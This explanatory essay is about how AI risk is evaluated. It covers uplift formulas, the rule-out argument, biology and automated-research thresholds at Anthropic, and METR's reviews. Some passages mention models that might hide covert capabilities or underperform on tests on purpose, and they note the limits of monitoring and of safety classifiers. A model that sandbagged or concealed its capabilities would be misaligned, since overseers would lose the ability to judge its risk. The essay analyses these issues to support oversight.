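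Scientists at SecureBio warn against taking much comfort from that gap. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock, Mak and four colleagues (2026) argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. If so, a test of advanced troubleshooting covers skills that some attackers wouldn't need, and a low score is less reassuring than it looks. However, very few novices in the laboratory trial completed the core tasks, so the need for even foundational skills seems to stop most beginners for a while.

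Musheno proposes that evaluators measure how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a particular harm. He pictures the point at which the harm becomes feasible as a gate, and the actor's existing resources, such as expertise, money, materials and access, as a ladder to which a model can add rungs. For instance, a model may explain uranium enrichment, but it can't supply centrifuges or fissile material, so its explanation is nearly useless to an ordinary person but possibly valuable to a state with a civilian nuclear industry.

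He would have evaluators specify the harm, the actor and the obstacle that the model weakens. They would also report how the model changes the speed, scale, reliability, secrecy or expertise involved, which human and physical constraints remain, and whether defenders gain too. The benefit to defenders matters most in computer security. After the break-in by OpenAI's models, for example, Hugging Face said that AI had helped its staff piece together over 17,000 recorded events within hours, a job that would otherwise have taken days.

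How much a model adds to what attackers can already do is closer to what people want to know than any benchmark score. It is also much harder to measure, because evaluators would need to know what capabilities real attackers already have, and attackers hide them.

Even a good measurement of uplift leaves open how much harm to expect. A simple way to write the extra harm that a model causes in a year is

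extra expected harm = N × (p₁ − p₀) × H.

Here N is the number of attempts, p₀ and p₁ are the chances that an attempt succeeds without and with the model, and H is the average harm from a success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten groups each make one attempt a year and the model raises their chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%. The uplift ratio is 5, and the model causes 0.04 extra successes a year, or one every 25 years. With 100 groups, it would cause one every 2.5 years, although the test scores and the uplift would be the same. The formula treats N as fixed, but a model that makes an attack look easier could lead more people to try.

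The little evidence about N comes from observing how people use models. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have contributed to biological weapons. The cases don't establish what the scientists intended, but they suggest that developers should worry about trained people as well as the novices most threat models focus on.

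The value of p₁ depends on a model's safeguards as well as its ability. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two share an underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cyber safeguards, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. A capability test run with safeguards off would give both the same score, but releasing Mythos to everyone would be riskier than releasing Fable.

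Safeguards can also fail without any change in the model. A commentary called *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons after finding an eleven-month gap in a classifier that screens conversations for dangerous use. Capability benchmarks could not have revealed that gap, because they test only what the model can do.

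### The rule-out argument

Developers have often avoided estimating most of these quantities by using the rule-out argument. If a model can't do even the simplified tasks in a test, it presumably can't help with the real ones. Then p₁ equals p₀, and the extra harm is zero whatever N and H are. This argument is the main reason benchmarks have strongly influenced decisions about risk even though they measure little of it.

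Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, identify two premises behind such arguments. The first is that a model which doesn't show an ability in testing probably can't cause harm with it. The second is that testers will see weaker "precursor" abilities before a model becomes dangerous. Developers need the second premise because they test only occasionally and keep improving their models between tests.

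Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reject both premises. They argue that a success proves a model can do at least that much, but a failure may only mean that the testers used the wrong tools. In one benchmark, a new scaffold raised the share of software flaws that GPT-4 Turbo could exploit from 5% to 71%.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that misuse is the easier case, because testers only have to be better than attackers at drawing out a model's dangerous abilities, and don't have to find everything it could ever do. Testers can use a version of the model without refusals and train it further on the dangerous task, which an amateur using a public service can't do. Barnett and Thiergart still doubt that current tests are thorough enough. Testers also lose their advantage once attackers can download or steal the model's weights, and they may never have had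 it over a well-funded state.

Testers have no such standard to beat when the risk is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A misaligned model might use abilities that no person had managed to draw out, or deliberately underperform on tests. Barnett and Thiergart's pessimism is much more convincing for misalignment than for amateur misuse.

Bayes' rule shows how much depends on the testers:

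P(capable | fail) = P(fail | capable) × P(capable) / P(fail).

Suppose that before testing, people estimate a 30% chance that a new model is "capable", meaning able to give serious help with the real harm. The table shows how three imaginary tests would change that estimate.

| Test | Capable models that pass | Other models that pass | Chance the model is capable if it fails | Chance the model is capable if it passes |
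|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard test, good elicitation | 95% | 30% | 3% | 58% |
| Hard test, poor elicitation | 50% | 30% | 23% | 42% |
| Saturated test | 95% | 90% | 18% | 31% |

A model's failure on the hard test cuts the estimate to a tenth of what it was if elicitation was good, but barely lowers it if elicitation was poor. A pass on the saturated test barely changes the estimate, so people have to judge the model on other evidence.

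### Whether warning signs come first

How much warning a precursor gives depends on how far it is from the dangerous ability and how fast models improve. Suppose a time horizon of P hours sets off the alarm, a horizon of D hours is dangerous, and the horizon doubles every T months. The warning time is then

T × log₂(D / P).

If the warning threshold is 8 hours and the dangerous level is 32, capability must double twice to get from one to the other. Developers would have 16 months to prepare at the eight-month doubling time that AISI once estimated for cyber tasks, but only a little over nine at its revised figure of 4.7 months. Even at the faster rate, a developer that tests every six months would catch the precursor with three to nine months left to act.

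This calculation assumes steady progress, which testers can't count on. A larger token budget alone raised AISI's estimate of the best models' cyber horizon about sevenfold, which would be more than enough to close the fourfold gap in the example. Barnett and Thiergart also point out that one underlying improvement could produce the precursor and the dangerous ability at the same time, in which case even constant testing would give no warning.

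Benchmarks have a mixed record so far as early warnings. Cybench scores rose over a long period, which gave ample warning that models were getting better at hacking. AISI's Zero Energy network gave no warning, because GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it and GPT-6 Astra solved it almost every time.

Developers don't treat either premise as secure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among the limitations of its misalignment assessment that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

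For misalignment, even a warning before release may come too late. Barnett and Thiergart note that developers train a model and often use it internally before they finish testing it, and a powerful misaligned model could do harm during that time. With misuse, a developer that finds a dangerous ability can still prevent harm by not releasing the model, provided nobody has stolen it.

### Biology thresholds at Anthropic

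Many developers have built the rule-out argument into their safety policies as capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise to add safeguards or hold a model back. These policies are easy to apply as long as models fail the tests.

In 2025 Anthropic applied its stronger ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out the risk. The company was still uncertain whether the model had crossed the threshold, as gentic.news notes. In effect, Anthropic had started asking for proof that the model was safe instead of proof that it was dangerous. This was a sensible response to an uncertain result, because unnecessary safeguards wrongly block some requests, while a lack of needed safeguards could do far more harm.

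A developer eventually runs out of stronger safeguards to add, and then has to slow down, stop or accept a risk it can't rule out. The AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports a dispute over this choice in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). The critic Nathan Calvin objected that Anthropic's revised policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company can't provide enough assurance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Whatever its merits, the change makes it harder to predict what Anthropic will do after an alarming test result.

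Anthropic now has one biology and chemistry threshold for known types of weapon (CB-1) and another for novel ones (CB-2). In November 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2. Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which teams with relevant expertise used the model on difficult research problems, including one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes the results from Anthropic's system card.

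Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 16 people who worked on the bacteriophage problem, 13 thought they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. But no report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

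These results come much closer to measuring uplift than a WMDP score does. If a working day is eight hours, 15 days is 7.5 times as long as the teams had. But both the graders' estimate and the participants' answers are opinions about what people could have done without the model, and a comparison group would give firmer evidence. The feasibility scores were also low, so a team may save time with the model and still not reach a workable plan.

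Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2, and thinks there is only a small chance that this modest improvement was decisive. He objects that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have crossed the threshold. He is also not convinced that the method will detect a sudden jump in advance, since someone may find a way around the models' present weaknesses.

The test results make that worry reasonable. If poor judgement is the main reason feasibility scores are low, a model that improved only in judgement could go from 3 out of 10 to a much higher score in a single release. If the reports fail for many unrelated reasons, progress should be slower and easier to anticipate. Publishing the graders' reasons in general terms would help outsiders tell which is more likely without revealing technical details.

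Under a single high threshold, any important step that a model still can't do counts as a reason to say "not crossed", even if the model has learned to do several others since the last test. gentic.news describes a proposal for intermediate warning levels, so that such gains would lead to more caution. For example, a developer might announce that it would add protections at a feasibility score of 5. Anthropic already acts a little like this, since it gave Mythos 5 protective measures for both thresholds even though it concluded that the model had not reached CB-2.

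### Judgements without a decisive test

Models now fail tests of AI research too rarely for the results to show the limits of their ability. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find a quick upper bound on the model's ability. The model solved some tasks that none of the public models METR had evaluated had solved, and METR could not establish a bound.

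METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. Its results also fitted the existing trend, and Anthropic supplied a little more evidence for the same conclusion. The judgement may well be right, but it is a forecast supported by examples, and METR wanted more time, tests and information to be confident in it.

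According to the commentary on Anthropic's risk report, by August the company still rated the risk from automated research as low but was less confident, because its best task-based tests had saturated. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

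The two conclusions are compatible, since an early warning is supposed to come before the risk is high. However, the disagreement shows how much depends on judgement when no test can determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz accepted Anthropic's decision on biology but rejected its finding that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for automated research. He cited METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

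An estimate like that addresses the threat more directly than RE-Bench does, because it concerns how fast a real laboratory works. But outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind it. METR explains in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so readers can't see the material that experts might disagree about.

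The risk of misalignment depends even more on what models cannot do. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) gave METR's view of Anthropic's claim that this risk was low. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

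The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but removed nothing. Private examples in the internal report made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If the main reason to think a model is safe is that its capabilities are limited, each improvement weakens the argument. A safety argument based on good monitoring could still hold for a more capable model, at least for a while, but developers have to redo an argument based on inability with every release. Anthropic's misalignment rating had already gone from "very low" to "low" in August.

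### Public benchmarks and classified ones

Private evidence often bears more directly on risk than a benchmark score does, but it is a poor basis for common standards. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, where companies don't yet make structured claims that an outsider could clearly verify or refute. She therefore considers calls for outside auditors premature, because auditors would have little to check.

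Public benchmarks allow limited outside checking. An outside tester can run several developers' models on the same tasks with the same tools and budget, which no developer's private trial allows. If a company says its model is too weak to be dangerous, it has to expect that someone else will try harder to get a high score from it. Outsiders can also check the test itself for mistakes.

Many faults in public benchmarks affect comparisons between models less than they affect claims about absolute risk. If 5% of the tasks are broken, every model loses about the same number of points and the ranking hardly changes. Contamination is more serious, because one developer may have trained on the answers while another filtered them out. Saturation makes ranking impossible, because all the models score near the maximum.

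Barnett and Thiergart have doubts about what tests can prove, but they think shared results are useful as reference points in debates about regulation. Without shared results, people who disagree about a model may not have the same facts. Ho and Berg found in 2025 that half of the developers they examined had published nothing about biological testing.

An outside group can also compare developers by examining several privately. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot of this approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which assessed the risk from misaligned agents working inside the companies. The approach can use evidence that no public benchmark contains, but it depends on the companies' cooperation and on what they allow the evaluator to publish.

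The US government planned a third, classified approach. The Next Web's *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests built to measure them* (2026) reported in July that federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking leading models, and that developers were complaining about the existing ad hoc checks. Standards were reportedly close to publication then.

CSIS's article, which discusses research from early August, still recommends that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation work with other agencies and the national laboratories to develop tests comparing what specific actors (novices, experts, organisations and states) can do with and without a model. This suggests that the testing Musheno considers most useful was not yet publicly in place. The agencies may still have met their deadline, because a classified process could begin without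 a public protocol.

A classified benchmark could include questions too hazardous to publish, and officials could design it around intelligence about real attackers, including the resources they already have. Unlike public tests, it would supply evidence about uplift and likelihood. But only people with a security clearance could check it for mistakes.
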